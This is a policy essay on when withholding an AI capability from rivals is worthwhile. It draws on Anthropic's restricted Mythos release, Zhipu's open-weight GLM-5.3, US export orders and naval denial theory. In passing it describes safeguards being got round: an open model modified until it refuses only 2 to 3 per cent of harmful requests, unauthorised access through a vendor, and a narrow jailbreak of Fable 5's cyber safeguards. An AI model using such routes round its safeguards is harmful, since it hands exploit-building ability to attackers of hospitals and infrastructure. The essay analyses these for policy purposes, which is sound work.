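# Withholding an AI capability from rivals for a limited time

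## Withholding an AI capability for a limited time: the question and the terms

On 7 April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, but did not release it to the public because it was so good at breaking into software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a programme that gave access to only about fifty organisations, most of which build or maintain important software. Less than six months later, on 29 September, Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that models with similar abilities "have now arrived". Its example was GLM-5.3, which the Chinese developer Zhipu AI (known abroad as Z.ai) had released in August for anyone to download.

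Anthropic had expected something like this. In its April announcement, it predicted that it would "not be long before such capabilities proliferate". The company wanted to delay attackers while defenders found and fixed flaws. A state can try something similar for its own advantage. In *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, Elbaum (2026) proposes that the US military negotiate a period of exclusive use of the strongest American models before the public gets them. In both cases, the holder tries to keep a capability from others for some months, accepting that they will eventually get it. The question is when that is worth doing.

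### Terms

A capability is something an AI system can do, separate from the particular model that does it. For example, Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3 can both build a working attack on a web browser. The distinction matters because a company can restrict access to its own model, but other companies' models can still have the same capability.

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, stored in a file. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model, so a thief with the weights of Mythos Preview could run it without Anthropic's permission. Companies like Anthropic therefore keep the weights to themselves and sell access through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests to the model and receive its answers. A bank that has Claude check its code this way gets a list of bugs but not the weights, and Anthropic can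 refuse the request or close the account. Elbaum worries that the answers are valuable in themselves, because a rival can train its own model on them, a shortcut called distillation.

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights for anyone to download, run and alter, as Zhipu did with GLM-5.3. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), such a release is irreversible because nobody can recall the copies. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reported that several developers had released modified versions of GLM-5.3 within days of its launch. Anthropic also made a modified copy. The original had refused more than 90 per cent of harmful requests, but the modified copy refused only 2 or 3 per cent on two of the three test sets.

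The remaining two terms come from computer security. A zero-day vulnerability is a software flaw unknown to those who could fix it. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. The flaw allowed an attacker to crash a machine just by connecting to it. An exploit is a program or procedure that uses a flaw to make software do what an attacker wants. Mythos Preview wrote one that chained several flaws in Linux, the system that runs most of the world's servers, and gave an ordinary user complete control of the machine.

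Finding a flaw and exploiting it are different capabilities, and many flaws never lead to an exploit. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a 16-year-old flaw that the model found in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, but that would probably be hard to turn into a working exploit. Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, was already good at finding flaws, but when given a set of flaws in the Firefox browser, it produced working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times when the researchers repeated the experiment, though against a test version of the browser that lacked some normal defences.

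The capability Anthropic withheld was therefore mainly the ability to build exploits. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) confirms that this was one of the main reasons for the limited release. Whether rivals have caught up also depends on which capability is being compared. By Zhipu's own figures, reported in CNA's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests*, GLM-5.3 had matched a later Anthropic model at finding flaws but was still well behind it at exploiting them.

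### Withholding and what people confuse it with

Withholding means keeping a capability one already has out of others' reach by restricting who may use or copy the system. Three other policies are superficially similar.

Withholding a capability differs from abstention, which means never building the system at all. R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Anthropic urged the leading laboratories to consider a coordinated pause in development. Such a pause requires the other laboratories to agree, and it leaves everyone without the new capability, including the laboratory that would have built it. A laboratory can withhold a capability without anyone's consent, and the appeal of doing so is that it can still use the capability itself. Anthropic could not have let the defenders of Linux or Firefox use Mythos Preview if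 it had declined to train it.

Withholding a capability is also different from keeping it secret. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, published its test scores and gave a price for participants in the programme. Carlini and colleagues also published digital fingerprints of exploits that they were not ready to reveal. Nobody can work out an exploit from its fingerprint, but once the exploit is public, anyone can use the fingerprint to check that Anthropic had it in April.

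A developer can also disclose a system to its government while withholding it from everyone else. An American executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary arrangement under which the government can test powerful new systems for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank, wants disclosure to cover any system at or above a developer's state of the art, whatever its stage of development. A company could comply with both and still withhold the system from its rivals. If it announces the capability publicly, defenders get a warning, but competitors also learn that the capability is achievable.

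Withholding a capability is also different from dominance, which is a lead across the whole field. A developer that trailed in everything else could still withhold the one capability it developed first, while a dominant developer could sell everything it had to anyone who paid. Anthropic's announcement also mentions dominance as an aim, arguing that the United States and its allies must keep a "decisive lead in AI technology", but the programme for defenders did not depend on it.

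### Against whom, and for how long

A contested capability is one that several actors are working towards and that none can keep to itself for good. AI hacking is an unusually clear example. Carlini and colleagues write that nobody explicitly trained Mythos Preview to find and exploit flaws; the skill came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working unsupervised. Any developer that trains a model to program better is therefore also making it better at hacking, whether or not it means to. Zhipu's account of GLM-5.3 fits this pattern. The company said in CNA that it had kept the base model of the earlier GLM-5.2 and trained it on longer and more varied tasks. Goldstein concludes in *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI* that efforts to contain the spread will "probably fail", because the leading companies have a record of matching one another within months.

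An actor can withhold a contested capability only for a limited time. The useful measure is the exclusive period, the time from when one actor reaches a capability until a given rival has an equal one. The length of this period can differ greatly from one rival to another.

Soon after the April announcement, Goldstein passed on a report that OpenAI, another American developer and Anthropic's closest competitor, was about six months behind. That gap matters a great deal for Anthropic's sales. It matters much less for the safety of hospitals and power stations, provided that OpenAI restricts access too, because two careful developers can keep a capability from attackers almost as well as one. Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* describes a parallel OpenAI programme meant to give defenders the same kind of head start.

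A foreign state has more ways to get the capability. It may have capable developers at home. According to Kumari, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation put GLM-5.3 about four months behind the American frontier on its cyber tests. A state can also steal a model's weights or distil the model. It may not need the model much, though. Some governments already have people who find and exploit zero-days by hand, so the model offers them speed and volume more than a new skill. The concern in Just Security is that Mythos-level models would extend such operations to "many more governments, and criminal groups".

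Criminal groups do not train frontier models, so they wait for somebody else to publish the weights or they get around the access controls, as at least one unauthorised group did with Mythos through one of Anthropic's vendors. The exclusive period against criminals therefore ends when the least cautious of the capable developers releases its model. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, estimated that GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model it had tested for hacking, was 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models. For open-weight models released between January and September 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months. The exclusive period against criminals is probably the one to watch in the Mythos case. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher whom Goldstein quotes, says the main worry about models of this kind is attacks on critical infrastructure by non-state actors.

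### The argument for temporary withholding

The case for withholding a contested capability for a limited time rests on five premises.

1. The holder has a capability that the rivals in question lack.
2. The holder can keep it from them for a useful length of time.
3. Somebody can use that time to do something valuable that would not otherwise get done.
4. The gain outlasts the exclusive period.
5. The gain exceeds the costs of withholding, including the costs of what rivals do in response.

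The argument fails if any one of these five premises is false. Someone who gives each premise an 80 per cent chance of being true, and treats the five as independent, should give the whole argument only about a one in three chance of succeeding.

Epoch AI, in *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of them tests of exploit-building, into a single index and plotted models' scores over time. Mythos Preview scored around seven months ahead of the trend. This supports the first premise, that Anthropic had something others lacked. It also gives a rough forecast for the second, because at the usual pace of progress the best models would have reached the same score about seven months later anyway.

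Critics have mainly disputed the claim that the holder can keep rivals out for long enough. After GLM-5.2 appeared in June, SecureWorld's *Alert* treated it as a test of the restrictions on Mythos and concluded early on that they had not slowed adversaries down, since a free download now performed in the same range. The security researcher Niels Provos and Saif Khan, a former architect of US export controls, have similarly argued that restricting American models does little without a plan for when comparable open models arrive. But the June comparison was about finding bugs. Kumari reports that on an Anthropic test of taking full control of a program, GLM-5.2 failed every task on which GLM-5.3 later succeeded. The criticism was premature in June, but it was a good forecast, because the more capable GLM-5.3 became available to download two months later.

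The third premise is harder to check than it looks because it depends on what would have happened otherwise. Fasano and colleagues credit the defenders in Anthropic's programme with finding more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. Some of those would have been found without Mythos Preview. Carlini and colleagues say that Opus 4.6, which anyone could already use, found serious flaws almost everywhere they looked. Flaws also have to be fixed after they are found, and when Anthropic made its announcement, software maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1 per cent of the potential vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview had discovered.

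Defenders make more lasting gains, because a flaw they repair stays repaired after attackers get an equal model. A military lead fades sooner. Elbaum grants that a head start is only temporary unless the armed forces use it to tune the model on their own fresh data and build it into working systems. The proposal also depends on new American models coming out every four to six months, so that an adversary finishes copying one just as the next is released. This would be a series of exclusive periods, and the holder would have to establish and protect a new lead in each.

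The holder gives up sales, so Elbaum wants the government to pay companies an "overmatch premium" for the delay. Withholding also has drawbacks for others. Just Security describes European allies as sidelined and expects Chinese companies to race harder to keep pace, through distillation or any other means they have. Zhipu used the restriction to promote GLM-5.3, arguing that small security teams and open-source developers should have such tools too.

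Reactions like these can shorten the exclusive period, so the premises are not independent. A longer period gives defenders more time to make repairs. It also leaves everyone who is not on the access list without the tool for longer, and gives them more reason to build or steal one.

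## Denial and control in maritime and military theory

Naval writers worked on a similar problem long before AI models existed. A navy with no hope of dominating the whole ocean often wants to keep an enemy out of some stretch of water for a few weeks or months, long enough to land an army or get a harvest to market. Naval theory distinguishes between control, which means being able to use the sea while stopping an opponent from using it, and denial, which means stopping the opponent whether or not one can use the sea oneself.

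### Command of the sea

The older idea is command of the sea, which the American naval officer Alfred Thayer Mahan made famous at the end of the 19th century. Mahan thought that capturing merchant ships, or even whole convoys, would not ruin a rich enemy. He thought this required "overbearing power" at sea, which only a great navy could have and which would drive the enemy's ships off the water or let them appear only as fugitives. The American admiral Stansfield Turner, in the U.S. Naval Institute's *Missions of the U.S. Navy* (1974), explains that Mahan's idea combined denying the enemy use of the sea with asserting one's own, and that both depended on having the stronger battle fleet. A navy that followed Mahan would therefore try to find and destroy the enemy's main fleet.

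In *Some Principles of Maritime Strategy* (1911), the British historian Julian Corbett argued that command of the sea means only control of the routes that trade and troops use, because, fishing aside, the sea is useful only for moving people and goods. He thought that people took the comparison with conquering land too far. A country that conquers a province can shut foreigners out and feed its army from the fields. It can do neither at sea, where neutral ships keep sailing and an army finds nothing to live on.

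Control of sea routes may be general or local, and permanent or temporary. Corbett warned that local command is nearly always temporary, because an enemy with an effective fleet elsewhere can come and break it. Temporary local command can still be enough to carry out an operation. In their war with Spain, the Americans had the ships to hold the Gulf of Mexico while they landed troops in Cuba, but they hesitated because an undefeated Spanish fleet was somewhere at sea. The Japanese, with a hostile fleet much closer, started shipping their army overseas before they had fought any naval battle.

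Even permanent and general command of the sea is never absolute. After the British admiral Hawke broke French sea power at Quiberon Bay, raiders still captured a British transport between Cork and Portsmouth and a merchant ship within sight of the Cornish coast. For Corbett, a state has command when its enemy can neither interfere with the state's trade and operations seriously enough to affect the outcome of the war nor carry on its own except at prohibitive risk.

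Corbett's test is useful for AI too. At least one unauthorised group got into Mythos through a vendor, but under this test a single leak is little evidence that the restriction failed. That depends on whether attackers got enough use out of the model to do much more damage than they could have done without it.

### Disputing command: the fleet in being

Corbett also disputed the assumption that when one side loses command of the sea, the other side gains it. In most naval wars neither side has command, and a navy too weak to win it can try to keep the sea uncommanded.

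Corbett's main example is from 1690, when England and the Netherlands were at war with France and the French concentrated their fleet first. The French admiral Tourville had about seventy large warships. Lord Torrington had about fifty-six in the Channel, and the rest of the allied ships were scattered between Plymouth, the Irish Sea and the route home from Spain. Torrington wanted to avoid battle, stay close enough to watch the French, and wait for the others to join him. He argued that the French could not attack shipping or the coast without great risk while an unbeaten fleet was nearby, but that everything would be at their mercy if they beat it. He described his plan as keeping "a fleet in being".

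Lord Nottingham, the minister in charge, misunderstood the plan. He thought Torrington meant to shelter in the Thames estuary straight away, and got the Queen to order a battle. Torrington fought off Beachy Head, disengaged as soon as the wind dropped, and retreated slowly eastward with a badly damaged fleet. According to Corbett, the plan largely worked anyway. The French followed as far as Dover, and by the time they could get back west, the endangered ships were safe in Plymouth.

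Nottingham's mistake is common. A fleet that sits in port is not "in being" in Corbett's sense, because the enemy can ignore it and use the sea. The weaker fleet has to stay active and threatening, which is difficult. Tourville, who was outnumbered the following year, doubted that anyone could keep this up for long. He thought a fleet that hovered near an enemy who wanted to fight would eventually have to fight, so he kept his own out of sight.

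A defensive fleet of this kind gains time for something else, but it cannot win anything at sea. In the Seven Years' War, the French avoided decisive battles and delayed the British conquest of Canada for five campaigns. This gave them the chance to take territory elsewhere and bargain with it, but they still lost Canada. Napoleon gained more from the delay. By the time the British won command of the sea, he had consolidated his power on land enough to fight on for nine more years without a fleet.

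### Sea control and sea denial

Turner thought that submarines and aircraft had made Mahan's kind of command impossible. In the First World War the German battle fleet failed to beat the British at Jutland, and Germany turned to surface raiders and then to submarines. The British tried to keep the submarines in by laying mines across the exits from the North Sea, but failed. The struggle for the Atlantic became a war of attrition in which large numbers of Allied ships and aircraft hunted a much smaller number of submarines. By 1945 it was nearly impossible to shut a submarine fleet out of the ocean, and enemy aircraft could make some waters too dangerous to enter.

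Turner therefore preferred the newer term "sea control", meaning control in limited areas and for limited periods. A navy might dominate the air, the surface and the depths around a group of ships until they got through. Any navy has to divide its effort between using the sea and denying it to the enemy, and the right division depends on the war. If the United States had to reinforce Europe across the Atlantic, it would put most of its effort into protecting its own ships. Off Vietnam nobody challenged American shipping, so the navy could put substantial effort into stopping the other side from sending men and supplies south by sea.

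Turner also discussed blockade, which is a very efficient way to cut an enemy off because it keeps the enemy's ships in port. It never succeeds completely, because some ships are already at sea when it begins. It also works too slowly to help when results are needed soon, and people usually find a way around it eventually. Restricting an AI model has a problem similar to that of the ships already at sea, since a rival may be most of the way to an equal model before the restriction starts.

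The naval scholar Milan Vego complained in the U.S. Naval Institute's *Getting Sea Control Right* (2013) that the US Navy often treated sea control and sea denial as the same thing. Vego defines sea control as the ability to use a given part of the sea, and the air above it, for military and other purposes during open hostilities. Sea denial, the main objective of the weaker side, aims only to stop an adversary, in part or in full, from using the sea for military and commercial purposes.

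Vego calls denial defensive. This describes its overall aim, since a navy may carry it out by attacking. A submarine that sinks a troopship is attacking, but the country that sent it may only be trying to avoid an invasion. Stronger navies also sometimes have to settle for denial, for instance after heavy losses early in a war or when they are fighting in two distant places at once. Under the definition in the Sri Lanka Navy's doctrine, a force can deny the sea to an adversary even when it is too small to secure the same water for its own side.

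### Anti-access and area denial

Military planners now usually call this anti-access/area denial, or A2/AD. *Sea Control* (Manning, 2020) gives the American military's definitions. Anti-access covers actions and weapons, usually long-range, that keep an opposing force from entering a region. Area denial covers those, usually shorter-range, that limit what the force can do once it has arrived. A defender layers the two so that an attacker keeps losing strength as it advances. Japan tried this in the Pacific in the Second World War with aircraft, fortified islands and better torpedoes. China now relies on ballistic missiles that can reach American bases, and on cruise missiles and air defences against forces that come closer.

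Denial is attractive because it is cheap. Manning describes the principle as trading a million-dollar missile for a billion-dollar ship. In 2006 Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, fired anti-ship missiles from the shore and damaged an Israeli warship enforcing a blockade off Beirut. The attack did not end the blockade, but Manning thinks a better trained or state-funded force could have ended it.

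### The western Black Sea

Ukraine had no major navy when Russia invaded in February 2022 and blockaded its ports. Russia also had a denial zone in the region. BlackSeaNews' *The Changing Military Balance in the Black Sea* lists the cruise missiles, long-range air defences and coastal batteries that Russia had in occupied Crimea to keep NATO away.

Ukraine began by attacking single ships. The landing ship Saratov burned in the port of Berdiansk in March 2022, and in April Ukrainian Neptune missiles sank the Moskva, the flagship of the Black Sea Fleet. According to the Ukrainian defence ministry's account, relayed in UATV's *Russia's Fleet Sinking*, losing the Moskva crippled the fleet's air defence and helped Ukraine to retake Snake Island. Ukraine then built up coastal missiles, long-range strike weapons and explosive naval drones. The Washington Times (2026) reports that repeated attacks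 on ships, dry docks and headquarters in Crimea forced much of the fleet out of the western Black Sea. Russia moved some ships from Sevastopol to Novorossiysk, in the eastern Black Sea.

Ukraine denied Russian ships only the waters close enough to its coast to enforce the blockade, and it did not have to destroy the fleet to do so. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *A sinking fleet* estimates that around 30 per cent of the fleet's combat assets had been destroyed or seriously damaged by early 2026. The ministry has reason to choose a high figure, so the true share may be lower.

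This had a large effect on trade. Russia withdrew in July 2023 from the UN-backed agreement that had let grain ships through, and in September Ukraine opened its own shipping corridor. The corridor carried close to 20 million tons in its first six months, according to CEPA's *Black Sea Successes and Ukraine's Path to Victory*, compared with about 30 million tons a year under the agreement. The corridor's annual rate was therefore about a third higher, but its total includes cargo other than farm products, so the two figures are not quite comparable.

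Ukraine could not clear the eastern Black Sea or fully protect its ports, and its shipping corridor had to stay close to shore. PISM's *Ukraine's Defence of Black Sea Basin and Trade Routes Remains Vital* notes that part of the corridor ran through Romanian and Bulgarian territorial waters. In February 2024, British intelligence judged that Russia could no longer interfere with the trade routes but could still strike Ukraine from ships in the east, Charter 97 reported. According to CEPA's *Kyiv Battles to Shelter Ports From Russian Onslaught*, a tenth of all Russian attacks on ports and ships since the invasion came in the 40 days from 2 December to 12 January of one winter.

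The corridor worked for nearly three years. Traffic had evidently stopped by 28 July 2026, when the Polish research centre OSW (2026) was discussing what Kyiv would do if shipping did not resume soon. Ukraine was meanwhile attacking Russian shipping further east. PRIO's *Ukraine ramps up drone strikes in the Sea of Azov* describes a blockade there, with drone strikes on ten fuel tankers and four ferries on 11 and 12 July. This is close to Corbett's uncommanded sea, since each side can disrupt the other's shipping but cannot reliably protect its own.

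Denial and control also overlap in this case. Ukraine pushed the warships back so that merchant ships could sail, and for a while they did. This fits the Sri Lanka Navy's doctrine, according to which denying the sea to an opponent can help to secure one's own use of it. But keeping the Russian fleet away did not keep the corridor safe once Russia found other ways to hit the ports and the ships.

### Two meanings of denial

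Strategists also use "denial" to describe a way of deterring an opponent. In 1960 the American political scientist Glenn Snyder divided deterrence into two kinds, and Rushby (2025) quotes the definitions in *An introduction to deterrence by denial*. Deterrence by punishment threatens to hurt an opponent who takes a particular action. Deterrence by denial rests on the "capability to deny the other party any gains" from that action. For example, an army strong enough to block an invasion can deter an opponent who sees that the invasion would fail.

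Zilincik (2026) argues in *Legacies Worth Considering* that people confuse this with the naval idea, and that plans for the South China Sea suffer as a result. He traces one meaning to a coercion tradition that civilian theorists of nuclear strategy developed after 1945, and the other to an older control tradition that goes back to Mahan and Corbett. The first two columns of the table follow Zilincik, and the third adds the withholding of an AI model for comparison.

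| | Coercion tradition | Control tradition | Withholding an AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the opponent loses | The prospect of reaching its goal | Freedom to move or act | Access to one system |
| Purpose | To change the opponent's mind | To limit what the opponent can do | To limit what the opponent can do |
| How openly | Openly, so that the opponent believes it | Often by surprise | Works whether or not the opponent knows |
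| Who does it | Any side that can; theorists prefer it to punishment | Usually the side too weak to take control | The side that got there first |

Frustrating an opponent's goal is different from denying them freedom of action. Zilincik gives the example of a society that makes itself resilient to terrorism. The terrorists can still do whatever they want, but their attacks achieve less. Denying freedom of action can also fail to frustrate a goal. Sun Tzu, the ancient Chinese writer on war, advised generals to put their soldiers where they could not retreat so that they would fight harder, so an enemy who surrounds such an army helps its general.

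Anthropic's programme for defenders involved both kinds of denial. Anthropic limited attackers' freedom of action by keeping them from using Mythos Preview. Defenders made attacks less rewarding by fixing flaws, like the resilient society in Zilincik's example. Attackers regained much of their freedom of action in August 2026, when Zhipu published GLM-5.3, but they could not exploit the flaws that defenders had already fixed.

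The row on openness also helps to explain the April announcement. A government that wants to deter an invasion has to show its army, because deterrence depends on the rival knowing about it. Withholding a model would work even if nobody knew about it, since a criminal who has never heard of Mythos Preview still cannot use it. Anthropic had other reasons to announce the restriction, such as warning defenders.

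Strategists disagree about how well deterrence by denial works. Rushby cites Michael Mazarr and Lawrence Freedman, who both think it is more reliable than threats of punishment. Rushby also cites Bryan Clark and Dan Patt, who want the Pentagon to abandon the idea because it is vague, costly and aimed at the wrong audience. Zilincik argues that one reason to prefer denial to punishment is that the defences can still be used to fight if deterrence fails. Repaired software likewise protects a hospital whether or not it deters attackers.

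### How far the comparison with AI holds

Mahan, Corbett, Turner and Vego wrote about navies, and Zilincik's main examples come from the South China Sea. None of these works applies its ideas to the release of AI models, so the comparison is an extension of them, and parts of it do not hold.

The biggest problem with the comparison is that sea denial uses force against something the opponent already has. Ukraine sank Russian ships, and the survivors moved away. Anthropic kept its model's weights private and controlled who could send requests to the model, but this didn't affect Zhipu's computers or engineers, and Zhipu carried on training. Ukraine could try to keep the fleet away for longer by building more drones. Once a developer has secured its weights and accounts, however, extra effort gains it no more time against a rival who is training a model independently, because the length of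 the exclusive period then depends on how fast the rival works.

Withholding an AI capability also differs from sea denial in which side uses it. Sea denial appeals to the weaker side because a country that cannot afford a fleet can still afford missiles. Only someone who has a capability can withhold it, so the withholder is the leader, at least in that area, and has already paid for the lead. Withholding therefore lacks the cost advantage that million-dollar missiles have over billion-dollar ships.

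Anthropic's motive fits the control tradition's account of denial, though its method does not resemble a minefield. Zilincik says that in this tradition, actors deny when they cannot control. Although Anthropic was the leader, it was arguably weak in this sense because it could not stop other companies from reaching the same capability. It therefore restricted the one thing it had power over, its own model.

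A minefield may bar both sides, because a simple contact mine sinks whichever ship hits it. A navy that mines a strait therefore gives up some of its own freedom to sail there unless it leaves a safe lane. The holder of an AI model can withhold it from others and still use it freely. Anthropic and about fifty other organisations kept using Mythos Preview while everyone else had no access. In naval terms this is control, because the holder can use the model and the opponent cannot.

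The closest match in the theory is therefore Turner's control in a limited area for a limited time, or Corbett's local and temporary command, where the "area" is a single capability. Corbett expected local command to be temporary because an undefeated fleet could always arrive from elsewhere. This reasoning applies quite well to AI, since another developer with enough chips and good engineers can always build the capability.

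Copying a model has no parallel at sea. Two fleets that want the same strait obstruct each other, and the one that loses it this year may win it back the next. A second person can run a model without using it up. If a thief copies the weights, the owner still has a working model but permanently loses exclusivity against that thief, and can regain a lead only by developing something better.

Software flaws are more like the sea than models are, because attackers and defenders compete over something they cannot both have. If their models are equal, they are looking for the same flaws in the same programs, so it matters who finds a flaw first. If the defender does, and gets the fix onto people's machines, the attacker can no longer use the flaw there. If the attacker does, the defender may learn of it from the damage. It may therefore be better to think of the model as a ship and the world's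 software as the water. The exclusive period is meant to let defenders find and fix as many flaws as possible before others have comparable models.

The treatment of neutrals also differs. Corbett pointed out that nobody can shut neutral ships out of the open sea, and he saw the effect on neutrals as the main legal difference between blockading a port and blockading a whole trade route. A developer that withholds a model shuts out everyone it hasn't chosen to let in, so a small hospital that means no harm is excluded by default along with a criminal gang. Vego's definition of sea control also assumes open hostilities, and Vego says that a navy has only influence in peacetime. Companies withhold models in peacetime, and most of the people they exclude are potential customers.

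### Three policies that could all pass for denial

Denying AI to a rival could mean threatening to sabotage its projects, keeping advanced chips from it, or withholding a finished capability, and these policies work in different ways.

A threat of sabotage belongs to Snyder's kind of denial if it is meant to persuade the rival that a project would fail. The rival has to know about the threat and believe it. The threatening state does not need an AI model of its own, so a state that is behind can attempt this, as it can attempt sea denial. If the state damages the rival's computers without warning, it is no longer trying to persuade the rival, and the policy belongs to the control tradition.

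Keeping chips from a rival also belongs to the control tradition, because it limits what the rival can build. Mahan's study of the Caribbean gives a naval example. A fleet based in Cuba could cut off the coal supply to an enemy fleet in Jamaica, whose battleships would have to leave when the coal ran out. Chips, like coal, are physical goods that can't be downloaded, so a government that stops a shipment keeps those chips from the rival, even if smugglers bring in others.

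Withholding a finished capability is the simplest of these policies to start, since the holder does not have to damage or block anything. It is also the only one that requires the holder to be ahead, and it does not interfere with the rival's own research. It can be combined with limits on chips, because a rival with fewer chips will probably take longer to train an equal model.

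## How developers and governments have held back AI models

Between April and August 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Zhipu each held back a finished model, and the US government got the two American companies to hold back more than they had planned. The restrictions differed in who made the decision and who could use the model in the meantime.

| Form | Who decides | Who can use the model |
|---|---|---|
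| Staged release | The developer | Selected users at first, then larger groups |
| Vetted access | The developer | People and organisations that pass a check of who they are and what they want the model for |
| Safeguarded public version | The developer | Everyone, but the public version blocks dangerous requests, and only vetted users get one with fewer blocks |
| Government order | A state | Only those whom the state licenses or exempts |
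| Early government access | The developer and a state, by agreement | Government testers first, then whomever the developer lets in |

A developer can combine these. Anthropic started with vetted access, widened it in stages and then published a safeguarded version.

### GPT-2 and Mythos Preview

OpenAI made staged release well known in 2019 with GPT-2, a model that could continue a piece of text in plausible English. That February it published only a small version, because it feared that people would use the full one to mass-produce fake news and spam. It published larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then two researchers from Brown University had trained and published a copy. Many people in the field thought OpenAI had exaggerated the danger, and they remembered this when other companies later called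 a model too dangerous to release.

Anthropic had better evidence in April 2026, because Mythos Preview had already broken into real software. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos #2* quotes the model's system card, which describes its tests and risks. In the card, Anthropic gave "the improvements in cyber capabilities" as its reason for restricting access. Anthropic named eleven launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. It also gave access to more than 40 other organisations.

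The partners could use the model to search their own software and open-source software for flaws, and to test their systems by attacking them. Anthropic set aside $100 million of free use. After that, partners would pay $25 for every million tokens (short pieces of text) they sent to the model and $125 for every million it wrote. The company also gave $4 million to open-source security groups and promised a public report within 90 days. According to Mowshowitz, it monitored partners' use but did not block their requests, because security teams need help that a public version would refuse.

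Anthropic did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available. It wanted to offer models of the same class to everyone once it had safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs, and it planned to try those safeguards first on a weaker model.

On 2 June Anthropic let about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries into Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water and healthcare. It wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built the safeguards needed for a general release. A week later it made a general release. Anthropic said afterwards that governments and outside firms had spent the preceding weeks testing the new model's safeguards, so they were presumably almost finished when it wrote this.

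On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) describes as the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5, the public version, passes sensitive cybersecurity questions to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to organisations that already had Mythos Preview. Both cost $10 and $50 per million tokens, less than half the earlier price.

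From then on, Anthropic sold anyone access to most of what the model could do and withheld mainly its hacking ability. Keeping that ability from attackers now depended on the model's safeguards rather than on limiting who could use the model. In April an attacker had to get onto a list of about fifty organisations or steal somebody's access, but in June an attacker could open an ordinary Fable account and look for a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets past those safeguards.

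In October Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, listed the four-month delay among nine decisions that he said had cost the company commercially but made AI safer. *"I take responsibility": Amodei defends Anthropic's race to the top* (Constantin, 2026) dates the delay from February, when Anthropic first had Mythos-class models, to June, when it made them generally available. For the first half of that time, the public did not know the model existed. Fable 5 launched only nine weeks after the announcement on 7 April.

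Neither figure covers the hacking ability, which Anthropic was still withholding in October. On 6 October it replaced the original programme, whose member organisations it had picked, with three tiers of access, and moved the existing members into one of them. Security professionals can now apply for access, but they have to qualify.

Amodei wrote that Anthropic had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". This is a fair description of its lead in sales, but only Anthropic and its partners had the model for the whole four months, and Anthropic could use it for its own work.

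### OpenAI and Zhipu

OpenAI also had a model limited to vetted users, GPT-5.5-Cyber. In late June the company made it more capable and less likely to refuse requests, and it then beat Mythos 5 on important benchmarks, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*. Two companies were then restricting access to roughly the same capability, each with its own list of approved users. An applicant rejected by one could try the other, so the restrictions kept attackers out only as well as the laxer company's checks did.

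Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and said it would wait about two weeks before publishing the weights, while it finished security assessments and strengthened safeguards. A group of launch partners got the model first. Baptista and Chen of Reuters noticed that the company's wording echoed Anthropic's. They quote Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, who believed that no Chinese laboratory had previously given safety as a public reason for delaying an open release.

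Zhipu added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and trained the model to reject malicious tasks. It also said that only verified users would get the most sensitive cybersecurity functions. That restriction is hard to reconcile with publishing the weights, because Zhipu can verify people who use GLM-5.3 on its own servers but not people who download the model and run it themselves. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that the company admitted it could not control how people changed or used the model once the weights were public. Anthropic demonstrated this within weeks with a modified copy.

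A two-week delay is enough to fix some problems with a model and give a few partners a head start. Zhipu's delay was short compared with the nine weeks between Mythos Preview and Fable 5, and when it ended, Zhipu released the model's hacking ability along with everything else.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In April the policy writer Dean Ball, whom Mowshowitz quotes, asked whether the US government would have let Anthropic run its own programme if it had as much control over AI companies as China's government has. In June the Commerce Department tried to gain some control of that kind.

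On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 went on sale, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. According to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, Anthropic now needed a licence to export or transfer its Mythos and Fable models, or to give any foreign person access to them. The rule applied wherever that person was, so it covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States as well as a customer in Toronto.

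Anthropic switched both models off for everybody, including American customers, whom Lutnick had not banned. Anthropic said it could not separate foreigners from Americans at such short notice. By its own account, it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people.

The letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Mayer Brown cites public reports that an American company had told senior officials about a way around the safeguards that gave access to the model's ability to find unknown flaws and write exploits. Anthropic described a much milder problem in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix the flaws. According to Anthropic, the model had found a few minor, already known flaws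 in the demonstration the company reviewed, and other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same.

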